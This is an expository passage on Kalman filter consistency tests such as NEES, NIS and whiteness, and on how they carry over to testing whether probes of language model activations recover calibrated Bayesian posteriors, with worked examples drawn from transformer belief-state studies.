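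How much the testimony should count depends on the kind of text the model is reading. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 that a door is open, then reads "The door is open". If the writer is describing the real door and gets such things right nine times in ten, the model should move to 0.9. If there's an even chance that the sentence comes from a novel and has nothing to do with the door, the probability of reading it is 0.7 if the door is open and 0.3 if it's closed, so the model should move only to 0.7. Both updates follow Bayes' rule exactly, so we can't call a readout of 0.7 wrong until we've settled what kind of text the model is reading.

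For most questions people ask language models, nobody can compute the correct posterior to compare with the model's internal state. Researchers can do this for some tasks with known rules or error rates. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, and the rules determine how every move changes it, so a researcher can work out the correct board after each move. A researcher can also invent a door and a camera that reports on it with known error rates, compute the correct posterior after each report, and compare it with what a probe reads from the model.

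## How engineers test whether a filter's confidence is deserved

Engineers who track real aircraft usually can't compute the correct posterior, because they don't know exactly how the pilot will fly or how the radar errs. But they can check whether the filter's errors are about as large as its stated variance implies, which is a weaker requirement. They call a filter that meets it consistent, which is different from being logically consistent. In *Weak in the NEES?*, Chen and colleagues describe such a filter as "'aware' of how wrong it could actually be".

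A later paper by much the same group sets out the conditions. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, require that

- the errors average zero, so that the estimates are not systematically too high or too low;
- the average squared error equals the stated variance;
- the innovations average zero, have the variance the filter predicted for them, and are uncorrelated with one another.

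A Kalman filter meets all of these if its equations and noise variances match the real system. They rarely do, so the 2018 paper allows a looser standard for practical work, in which the stated variance should be at least as large as the real squared error but not very much larger.

### NEES

The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, tests the estimate directly. For one quantity,

NEES = (true value − estimate)² / stated variance

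Suppose a filter estimates a value as 2.2 with a variance of 0.5, and the true value is 3.2. The NEES is the squared error divided by the variance, so here it is 1/0.5 = 2. A consistent filter's NEES averages 1, because its squared error equals its variance on average. For a state with n quantities, engineers use eᵀP⁻¹e instead, where e is the vector of errors and P is the covariance matrix, and the expected value is n. An average well above n means the filter is overconfident, and one well below n means it is too cautious.

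Engineers judge whether a filter's NEES is too high by comparing it with the range expected of a consistent filter. If the errors follow a bell curve, the NEES of a consistent filter follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of n squared draws from a standard bell curve. For a three-dimensional state, 95 per cent of single values fall between 0.22 and 9.35. Engineers can learn almost nothing from one run with so wide a range, so they simulate the same problem many times with fresh noise and average the results. With N runs, N times the average follows a chi-square distribution with N × n degrees of freedom. For 50 runs and three dimensions, that is 150 degrees of freedom, with a 95 per cent interval of 118.0 to 185.8. Dividing by 50 gives an interval of 2.36 to 3.72 for the average.

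The last column of the table below shows how often the test would detect a filter whose stated variances are half what they should be.

| Runs averaged | 95% interval for a consistent filter | Chance of catching halved variances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 to 9.35 | about 20% |
| 10 | 1.68 to 4.70 | about 80% |
| 50 | 2.36 to 3.72 | over 99.9% |

Many short runs test a filter better than one long run. A filter's error carries over from step to step, so an estimate that is 3 metres off now will probably be about 3 metres off a moment later. As a result, 100 successive values of NEES contain far less information than 100 independent ones. A single run can also have a fault, such as a slightly misaligned radar, that affects every error in it.

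NEES also cannot tell an engineer what is wrong. As Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch*, show, its expected value for one quantity is

(actual variance + bias²) / stated variance

An average of 2 might mean that the stated variance is half the real one, or that the variance is right and every estimate is off by one typical error in the same direction. Increasing the stated variance would correct the first fault but only hide the second. To tell them apart, Yan and colleagues divide each error by the filter's stated typical error and then flip signs at random. The original errors are noticeably more lopsided than the flipped ones if the estimates are biased, and look similar to them otherwise. Combined with other measures, this test gave the right diagnosis in 80 to 100 per cent of simulated cases. On real data from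 a radio positioning system, the combined procedure showed that the filter was biased and overstated its variance while the receiver stood still. NEES had not revealed this, presumably because bias raises it and an overstated variance lowers it.

### NIS and whiteness

NEES needs the true state, which an engineer has only in a simulation or when a much better instrument is watching the same target. The normalized innovation squared, or NIS, avoids this by testing the filter's predictions of its own measurements:

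NIS = innovation² / (P + R)

where P + R is, as before, the variance the filter predicts for the innovation. In the worked Kalman example, the first innovation was 3 and its predicted variance 5, for a NIS of 1.8. The second was −0.4 with a predicted variance of 2, for a NIS of 0.08. A surprise reading of 50 would have given about 1,133. The expected value is 1 for each quantity measured. The paper *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* shows that the test is equivalent to a standard Bayesian check, which asks how surprising the data are under the forecast the model made before seeing them.

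A consistent filter's innovations are independent of one another, so an engineer can average NIS over time within a single real run. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) states that K times the average over K steps follows a chi-square distribution with K × m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of quantities measured. This assumes that averages over time in one run match averages across many runs. With one measured quantity, the 95 per cent interval for the average is 0.32 to 2.05 for 10 steps and 0.74 to 1.30 for 100. Because a car's tracker may have only a few readings before the traffic changes, Griebel and colleagues designed a test that reports how much evidence its result is based on.

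A badly tuned filter can have the correct average NIS. Chen, Biggie and colleagues simulated a moving particle whose true noise settings were 1, 2, 0.2 and 0.1. A filter with the settings 0.855, 3.000, 0.122 and 0.294 still had an average NIS of 2, the correct value for two measured quantities, because the settings that were too high offset those that were too low. Its NIS values had the wrong variance, however, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking the variance as well as the mean.

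A low average can also mislead, because it might reflect discarded measurements rather than a cautious filter. Many trackers discard any measurement too far from the prediction, assuming it belongs to another object. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that this removes the largest innovations, so the average over the remaining measurements no longer has its usual expected value.

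The whiteness test looks for patterns over time. "White" is an engineer's word for noise in which earlier values don't help predict later ones. For innovations ν with mean zero, the correlation between values ℓ steps apart is

r(ℓ) = Σ νₖ νₖ₊ℓ / Σ νₖ²

With K innovations, a consistent filter's r(ℓ) should stay within about ±1.96/√K in 95 per cent of cases. If a prediction that is too low makes the next one likely to be too low as well, the filter has left information unused. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) states that white innovations imply that the filter has extracted all the information in the data. Dey, Chakrabarti and colleagues checked the first 100 lags in filters that estimated reaction rates in cells (*A Kalman Filter Approach for Biomolecular Systems with Noise Covariance Updating*, 2017). A fixed process noise left a pattern in the innovations,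 and recalculating the noise at each step from the current estimates could remove the pattern.

An estimate can be accurate even when the filter fails the whiteness test. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) describes a filter for Italy's third wave of COVID-19 that was accurate on simulated data even though its innovations were not white. Integrating the equations more precisely left the pattern in the innovations essentially unchanged, which ruled out integration error as the cause. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a linear system with fixed equations, white measurement noise and independent process noise, the innovations are white if and only if the process noise is. Under those conditions, a pattern in the innovations means that the system's own disturbances have a pattern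 missing from the filter's model.

### A tracker that was cautious and overconfident at once

NEES and NIS can lead to opposite conclusions about the same filter. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulated a drone flying past a mobile phone mast. A phone on the ground transmitted its routine signals, and the mast picked up their echo from the drone. From each echo, the mast measured the length of the path from phone to drone to mast, the rate at which that length was changing, and the echo's bearing. A filter used these three measurements to estimate the four components of the drone's position and velocity in two dimensions, assuming the drone's height was fixed.

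The average NIS was 0.55, against an expected 3, so the uncertainty in the filter's measurement predictions looked much too large. But the average NEES was 23.29, against an expected 4, so the squared errors in the state estimate were nearly six times what the filter's covariance implied.

Adjusting the measurement noise R can't fix this. Raising R increases the stated variance and lowers NEES, but it pushes NIS even further below 3. Lowering R does the reverse. Gurung and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the path lengths, which were about 8 metres too short every time, with a scatter of only 2.3 metres. The filter was set up for a scatter of about 8 metres and no bias. They attribute the rest to the filter's simple model of the drone's motion and height.

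A one-dimensional example shows how the bias makes a filter overconfident. Suppose a filter starts with no information about the position of a stationary target, assumes a noise variance of 64, and receives readings that are all 8 metres short with a scatter of 2.3. After 16 readings its variance is 64/16 = 4, but its error is still about 8 metres, so its NEES is about 16. The next reading agrees well with the previous ones, so its expected NIS is only about 0.08. After 64 readings the variance is 1 and the NEES is about 64, while the NIS has hardly changed. The innovations are white throughout. Each new reading agrees with the earlier ones and increases the filter's confidence in the wrong position. Robots that map a building can become certain of a distorted map in the same way.

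Discarded measurements may also account for some of the drone tracker's low NIS. The tracker ignored detections whose normalized innovation was above 16, and Gurung and colleagues found that bearing errors intermittently pushed detections past that limit. The discarded measurements could not explain the NEES, however, and the researchers advise against using the filter's uncertainty estimates in anything downstream. A different kind of evidence helped. In an offline simulation that added a second phone and a mast antenna that could also sense elevation, a filter estimating six quantities, including height, had an average NEES of about 4.3. The expected value for six quantities is 6, so this filter slightly overstated its uncertainty.

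### Translating the tests for a probe

To apply these tests to a language model, a researcher has to decide what plays each part.

| In a filter | For a probe |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether a statement is true, or some other quantity behind the text |
| Estimate | The readout |
| Stated variance | p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no quantity with readout p; for a continuous one, a spread that the readout must supply |
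| Measurement | The next piece of evidence in the text |
| Innovation | What came next, minus the prediction of it |

Computing NEES requires readouts and true answers for many cases with independent errors. The readouts for 100 sentences built from one template may all be wrong for the same reason, as may a filter's estimates at 100 moments in one flight. Adding the negation of every statement doubles the list but adds no evidence if the readouts are coherent, because 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation have the same size of error.

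An ordinary linear probe for a continuous quantity, such as the temperature in a story, returns one number with no variance, so its NEES can't be computed. If a probe returns a distribution that isn't a bell curve, researchers can use the test in *How to tell a bad filter through Monte Carlo simulations*. For each case, they record how much of the predicted probability lies below the true value. If the distributions are right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures the largest departure from an even spread. If the probe is overconfident, too many shares fall near 0 or 1.

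The NIS and whiteness tests are tempting to use on language models because they don't need true answers, and text is more plentiful than settled truths. The whiteness test needs the evidence in order, in sequences long enough to show patterns. (A related property concerns the readouts themselves, which should not drift in a predictable direction if the credence is coherent.) But both tests need a prediction of the next measurement, which a researcher could get from two places.

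One thing to test is the model's own output, since the probabilities it gives to the next token are predictions that anyone can compare with the text that follows. Good results would show that the model is calibrated about text, but not that its beliefs about the world behind the text are calibrated, just as the drone tracker's modest predictions did not show that it knew where the drone was. Suppose a thousand web pages repeat the same myth. A model could predict with perfect calibration how often the next page will repeat it, while an internal estimate that treats each page as independent evidence becomes nearly certain that the myth is true. White innovations would also be weak evidence, because training rewards a model for exploiting any predictable pattern in its errors, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with truth.

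Bad results on tokens wouldn't settle the matter either, since the temperature setting alone can ruin the calibration of the output probabilities.

The other source is the readout, combined with known facts about the evidence. With the robot's door and camera, a readout of p implies that the next report will be "open" with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). This tests the readout, but not very sensitively, because the camera is noisy. Suppose the readout is 0.95 in cases where the door is open only 75 per cent of the time. It then implies that 58 per cent of the next reports will be "open", but only 50 per cent will be. The normalized squared error of these predictions averages 1.05, compared with 1 for a calibrated readout, and a researcher would need about 150 doors for that excess to reach two standard errors. The same ratio averages 4.8 when computed for the door itself, using the true answers.

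### The yes-or-no case

For a statement with readout p and truth y, where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, NEES becomes

(y − p)² / (p(1 − p))

If a language model's readouts are calibrated, the squared error of each readout p, divided by its expected value p(1 − p), averages 1. At p = 0.95, this ratio is 1/19, or about 0.05, when the statement is true and 19 when it is false. Calibration means that 95% of statements given this probability are true, so the average is 0.95 × 1/19 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.

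Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 statements, and 80 of them are true. The average squared error is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²)/100 = 0.1825. If the probabilities were accurate, the expected squared error would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the actual error is about 3.84 times the expected one.

The chi-square interval for 100 values, 0.74 to 1.30, assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it is not a suitable benchmark for the 3.84 here, where an error can take only two values. For a calibrated readout, the variance of the ratio is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4, which is about 17 at p = 0.95, whereas the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom has a variance of 2. The standard error for 100 statements is therefore about 0.41 instead of 0.14. A calibrated probe would stay inside the chi-square interval only if 4, 5 or 6 of the 100 statements were false, which happens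 about half the time, so a researcher using the engineers' bounds would wrongly reject it about half the time.

The right bounds come from counting false statements. If each of 100 statements has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the number of false ones should nearly always be between 1 and 10, giving an average ratio between 0.24 and 1.95. Twenty false statements give a ratio of 3.84, far outside those bounds. Testing more extreme readouts requires much more data. At 0.999, a single false statement adds 999 to the sum, and 100 statements would normally include no false ones, so a test of that size could do little to show whether 0.999 should have been 0.99.

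The ratio also can't detect miscalibration at p = 0.5, where it equals exactly 1 whether the statement is true or false. A probe that gave 0.5 to 100 true statements would pass this test, but it would fail the condition that errors average zero, because its errors would average 0.5. Researchers therefore need to check the average error as well as the ratio, and to group the statements by readout when they do.

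Grouping by readout may not be enough. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to 100 statements about geography, all of them true, and to 100 about medicine, of which 90 are true. Overall, 95 per cent of the statements are true, and the average ratio is exactly 1. But the probe is underconfident about geography (a ratio of 0.05) and overconfident about medicine (1.95). These errors cancel in the average, as the two wrong settings did in the particle filter.

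### Calibration and informativeness

A filter can pass every test of its errors while providing almost no information. Suppose aircraft on a certain route are spread around its midpoint with a standard deviation of 30 kilometres. A program that ignores the radar and always reports the midpoint, with a variance of 900 square kilometres, has an average NEES of 1. Likewise, if 70 per cent of a set of statements are true, a probe that assigns each a probability of 0.7 is calibrated, and its average ratio is 0.7 × 0.3/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7/0.3 = 1.

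So a test of consistency has to go with a test of how much the estimates tell us, and a proper scoring rule covers both. Yan and colleagues use two. The first is the negative log-likelihood, which for a bell curve with stated variance V is

½ × (NEES + ln V + ln 2π)

Lower scores are better, and the ln V term penalises vague estimates. A working radar filter with a typical error of 100 metres has a variance of 0.01 square kilometres. If it is consistent, its score is about 5.7 lower than the midpoint program's, though both have an average NEES of 1.

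The other score is the energy score. It is the average distance between the truth and a random draw from the filter's distribution, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Yan and colleagues found in simulations that the energy score penalizes excessive caution more than overconfidence, whereas the log-likelihood does the opposite, and they use this difference to work out which fault a filter has. For a yes-or-no quantity, the energy score is the Brier score.

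On the set of statements where 70 per cent are true, a constant estimate of 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.21. A calibrated probe that gives 0.9 to three quarters of the statements and 0.1 to the rest scores 0.09, but the consistency tests do not distinguish it from the constant.

The Brier score also splits into parts that show what a failing probe got wrong. In the example with 80 true statements out of 100, the average of 0.1825 is the sum of 0.15² = 0.0225, the penalty for reporting 0.95 when the frequency was 0.80, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the penalty for not distinguishing the 20 false statements from the true ones. Changing every readout from 0.95 to 0.80 would remove the first part and leave the second. The negative log-likelihood penalizes the overconfidence more heavily. Its average is 0.64 for this probe, compared with 0.50 for readouts of 0.80 and 0.69 for readouts of 0.5, so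 the overconfident probe scores only a little better than one that always reports 0.5.

An estimate can score well without having come from the evidence. In *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model*, the filter estimated the number of recovered people accurately, although the daily figures it received had almost no effect on that estimate. The estimate was accurate because the researchers had set its starting value from surveillance data and the equations carried it forward. Similarly, a language model's readout for a well-known fact might be accurate because it was fixed in training, regardless of the prompt. To find out, a researcher would have to change the evidence in the prompt and see whether the readout changes.

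## Whether activations track a Bayesian posterior

A readout that moves when the evidence changes might still move by the wrong amount. The most exact checks use data generated by rules the researcher wrote, so the researcher can compute the correct posterior at every step.

### Hidden Markov models

The tokens usually come from a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who knows the rules must infer the state from the tokens. The door robot had the same problem with camera reports instead of tokens, and the Bayes filter solves it exactly.

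For each token x, let T(i → j, x) be the probability that an HMM in state i emits x and ends up in state j. After seeing x, the observer's belief becomes

new belief(j) = η · Σ belief(i) · T(i → j, x)

where the sum runs over i and η again rescales the total to 1. Prediction and update happen together here because T covers both the move and the token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an HMM that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three positions probability 1/3. If she then sees 0 followed by 1, she can be certain that a random digit comes next, because no other position fits. If she sees 1 followed by 0, two positions remain equally likely, one where a 0 comes next and one where a 1 does.

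In all three situations (on arrival, after 01 and after 10) she should give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being 1, but her beliefs about the HMM's hidden state are quite different. After 01, but not after 10, she knows that the digit after next is a 0. So a system that stored only its forecast of the next token would lose information that it needs one step later. Researchers can use this to distinguish an estimate of the hidden state from a forecast of the text.

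### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict tokens from hidden Markov models, without showing them the hidden states. They computed the correct posterior for every input sequence, then fitted a linear regression from the activations to the posteriors. The method is much like training a truth probe, except that the targets are exact probabilities instead of labels of 0 and 1. If the correct probability for a sequence is 0.95, the researchers can check how close the readout comes to it.

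The first HMM, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, because each token maps the whole set to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The regression found a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space on which the projected activations formed nearly the same fractal.

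A flexible enough regression might reproduce any pattern, so Shai and colleagues shuffled the posteriors among the sequences and fitted the regression again. The target points still formed the same fractal, but the regression now put every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and got a similar error on the other 80 per cent.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test because its next-token probabilities and its posterior determine each other. A second HMM, RRXOR, doesn't have this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of beliefs as represented in the transformer's activations. These distances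 matched the true distances between the beliefs with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The activations thus distinguished between beliefs that give the same next-token forecast.

For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues needed the activations from all the layers together to recover the posterior, because no single layer contained all of it. A researcher who probed the layers one at a time might have concluded that the transformer was not tracking the posterior. They also acknowledge that they found a representation of the posterior but did not test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updating.

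These HMMs had three to five states, and text about the world involves vastly more. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes at once and combined their outputs into single tokens. A joint posterior over all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate posteriors need only 10, about as many as the trained transformer used. This is like a filter that keeps a variance for each quantity and drops the covariances, which loses nothing if the processes are independent given the tokens. But when the processes were linked, the transformers still tended towards separate posteriors early in training, which made their predictions somewhat worse, and they added the missing dimensions only gradually.

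### Transformers that match the exact answer

A posterior that can be read from the activations may still be rough. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks to test how accurate a transformer's inference can get. In these tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", the right answer is known at each step and there are far too many possibilities to memorize.

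In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, and the transformer sees the pairs one at a time. Before the first pair, all 20 outputs are equally likely and the uncertainty is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. It falls to 1 bit when two outputs are left. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. In another task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, whose probabilities were listed at the start. Over 20 steps, the average error was 0.000075 bits. A network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits.

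Two distributions can be equally uncertain and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found them nearly identical. However, their paper describes the transformer's target in the HMM task inconsistently, as the next observation in one place and the hidden state in another. If it was the hidden state, the transformer was given information in training that the transformers in the Mess3 experiment had to infer.

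In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) compared transformers with the Kalman filter. They trained the transformers on thousands of randomly generated systems, each with a hidden state of eight numbers that moved according to linear equations. The prompt gave the equations, the noise variances and up to 40 noisy measurements, and the transformer predicted the next measurement. As prompts grew longer, its predictions moved away from those of regression methods that ignore the motion and came closest to the Kalman filter's. Withholding the noise variances made little difference. When the equations of motion were withheld as well, its predictions resembled those of a crude regression. With a hidden state of only two numbers, however, the transformer came close to a Kalman filter that had all the withheld information.

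Akram and Vikalo's transformers output a single number with no variance, so at most they reproduced the mean of a Kalman filter's belief. But the filter uses its variance to compute the gain, and the gain to update the mean, so a transformer that kept matching the filter's means would need something with the same effect as the variance. Comparing outputs can't show where in the transformer that is, or whether it is a variance.

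Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined the activations of small transformers in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Their data consisted of groups of three tokens. One token stood for a cause, plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two stood for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group used. The tokens came in random order, so the transformer often had to predict the cause from its effects. If the probability of a match is 0.8, one "plus" effect makes the odds on a "plus" cause 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the effects disagree, the probability of a "plus" cause is 0.5.

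For one of the three alphabets, training never included predicting the cause from both effects. The 45 transformers, with only 4,051 parameters each, still made fairly good predictions in those cases by applying what they had learned from the other two alphabets. Attention roughly averaged the vectors of the two effects, so the direction that encoded belief about the cause had only three values (plus, minus and zero), and a probe along it could not distinguish one "plus" from two. But averaging also shortened the rest of the vector, and the network's last normalization step divides each vector by its size. This enlarged the belief component when there were two effects, so the second effect still influenced the prediction. In the alphabet with the missing cases, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the others, so the second effect had too little influence.

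A probe that read this direction right after attention would have returned the same value for posteriors of 0.8 and 0.94. The second piece of evidence would have seemed to have no effect, though it did affect the final prediction.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activation along the belief direction and measured how the model's predictions of the cause and of the effect still to come changed. If the cause is "plus" with probability 0.8, the effect should be "plus" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two predictions moved together about as Bayes' rule requires. This is better evidence than a high R², because we would have no reason to expect a direction that only correlated with the posterior to move both predictions in the right proportion.

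### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

The tests so far all used invented languages with at most a few hundred tokens. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) found a way to run the same kind of test on text close to English, by adding one hidden variable to the text as a language model wrote it.

The teacher, the model that wrote the text, was Google's Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of directions associated with features of text, and picked eight unrelated directions. While the teacher wrote each token, Jerpelea added one of the eight to its activations, which slightly changed the words it was likely to choose. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring, and at each token the current direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of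 its two neighbours, so each lasted about 20 tokens on average. The result reads like slightly odd web text, with no explicit mention of the hidden variable, which is the current direction.

An optimal observer can still compute the correct posterior. It uses the teacher to calculate how probable the next word would be, given the text so far, under each of the eight directions. The Bayes filter then combines these eight probabilities, which correspond to the robot's camera error rates, with the probabilities of moving given by the ring. The result is exact only if each token depends on nothing but the visible text and the current direction, so Jerpelea recomputed the teacher's memory of the text, without steering, at every token.

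A new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, then learned to predict this text by training on 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. It never had access to the teacher or the directions. Jerpelea fitted a linear probe to predict the optimal observer's posterior from the student's activations on 4,000 fresh documents, and tested the probe on 1,000 more.

| | R² with the correct posterior | Most probable state is right |
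|---|---|---|
| Optimal observer | 1 (by definition) | 76.2% |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Student trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 12.5% |

The readout from the student's best layer accounted for about half the variation in the correct posterior (R² = 0.49) and identified the direction about three quarters as often as the optimal observer. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the optimal observer can query the teacher for each direction's effect on every word, while the student had to learn these effects from examples. The probe may also have missed part of what the student had learned, and we can't determine from R² how much each contributes to the gap.

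The third row of the table is the most informative. The student in that row learned from text with the same eight directions and the same 0.95 chance of staying, but each switch was equally likely to go to any of the other seven directions. It had never seen the ring, yet it scored nearly as well on the ring documents. Jerpelea's explanation is that each token is weak evidence about the current direction, and enough tokens together identify it, whatever the observer assumes about switches. Knowing the ring helps mainly right after a switch, when it rules out five of the seven possible destinations.

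The second student was still tracking something. It had learned a rule for how the direction changes, but the rule was wrong for these documents. Similarly, a Kalman filter with slightly wrong equations of motion follows an aircraft well on straight stretches but falls behind on turns. R² is therefore a poor test of whether a model has the right transition rule, because a model with the wrong one can still get most of the score.

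Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the ring. As a check, Jerpelea compared the two students on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring can't help, and found their scores indistinguishable. Comparing them on the tokens just after a switch, where the scores should differ most, would have been a more direct check.

Jerpelea found separate evidence that the first student had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each direction, using only tokens from before the first switch to exclude traces of a neighbouring direction. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted the averages best. The true order did not fit unusually well for the student trained on random jumps or for another trained on unsteered text. But Jerpelea did not alter any activations, so these results can't show that the student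 used its estimate when it predicted words.

### From decodable to tracked

Even if a probe recovers the correct posterior almost perfectly, the probe itself might be computing it from activations that only record the tokens, as with the Othello boards.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested this on six ordinary language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 HMMs, most of them invented for the experiment. The models had to learn each HMM's rules from the sequence alone. Near the end of each sequence, linear probes recovered the posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Shuffled posteriors gave very low scores, as they had for Mess3.

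In a harder control, Balcells and colleagues generated letters independently of one another, so there was no hidden state to track. They then computed the posterior that an observer would have formed from the last few letters if she had wrongly assumed that the HMM produced them. For three of the four HMM families, probes recovered much of this posterior too. The activations evidently contained enough information about recent letters for a linear fit to approximate it.

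A high R² therefore matters only to the extent that it exceeds such a baseline. It did for most of the HMMs, and the margin tended to be larger where theory predicted. When Balcells and colleagues changed the activations to encode a different belief, the models' predictions moved toward the ones that belief implied. Encoding a random belief did not have this effect. They conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction.

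*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from similar experiments. It compares the posterior with the internal quantities of simpler methods, including one that uses only the last four symbols. In Qwen-3-1.7B, altering the activations to match this short-window method strongly affected predictions, even for HMMs where older evidence was still useful. The paper concludes that language models rely on finite windows rather than optimal step-by-step inference.

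The disagreement is partly about how good an approximation has to be. Balcells and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, though some did better. Such a predictor meets the weak requirement for tracking because its estimate varies with the facts, but it fails the strong requirement whenever relevant evidence is further back. So far, small transformers trained for a task can come very close to the full posterior, while general-purpose language models approximate it only partly when a prompt contains data from an unfamiliar source.

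Dai and colleagues also found two cases in which the posterior was readable but did not affect the model's predictions. A probe could recover the posterior well from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly at the task, but the model's predictions didn't follow it. In Qwen-3-1.7B, for HMMs with noisy symbols and slow changes, the posterior was readable from the first few layers. Replacing the whole activation in those layers with one from a different sequence did not redirect the prediction, though the same replacement did in later layers. One likely reason is that later layers attend to the earlier tokens, which the replacement did not change, and compute the prediction from them.

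### A running estimate or a fresh calculation

Unlike a Kalman filter, a transformer has no running summary to overwrite. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) describes its memory as a write-once store, where each token adds vectors that later tokens can read but not change. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers regardless of the text's length, while a Bayes filter performs one update per token.

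Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets around this when it learns Mess3. Attention can add up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once, but each contribution depends only on its own token and how long ago it appeared. So the transformer starts from the belief it would have with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each token:

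belief ≈ p(state) + Σ [p(state | this token alone) − p(state)]

The corrections shrink with distance, because the hidden state may have changed since. A version of Mess3 shows how this differs from a filter. Each state has a different most likely token, which it emits 60 per cent of the time, and it emits each of the others 20 per cent of the time. At every step the HMM stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The table gives the probability of state A after a run of A's most likely token.

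| Tokens in the run | Bayes filter | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overstates confidence because it counts each token in full, even when earlier tokens already provided the same evidence. Piotrowski and colleagues found activations that match the sum after attention, and activations that match the correct posterior after the small neural network that follows, which transforms one into the other. The transformer therefore computes roughly the same posterior as the filter, but it never does so by updating the previous posterior.

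Deeper transformers could be more like filters, since later layers can build on results from earlier positions. Agarwal and colleagues believe theirs learned a recursive procedure. They trained it on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on longer ones. The error grew smoothly, with no jump at step 20, but it rose from 0.000075 bits to 0.0125 at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, a nearly 400-fold increase. A filter does the same arithmetic at step 50 as at step 5, so its error would be unlikely to increase like this. The transformer's procedure seems at least partly fitted to the lengths it was trained on.

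Unlike a transformer, Mamba carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next. On the HMM task, its error was 0.024 bits, about half the 0.049 bits of a comparable transformer. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, also carries a state but had an error of 0.41 bits, so carrying a state does not guarantee a low error.

The limits are clearest when every update depends on the result of the one before. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), networks had to track five objects through a long series of swaps. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, an ordinary transformer got the final arrangement right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version that passed a state from token to token was right 97 per cent of the time. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that any model that can process its whole context in parallel has this kind of limitation.

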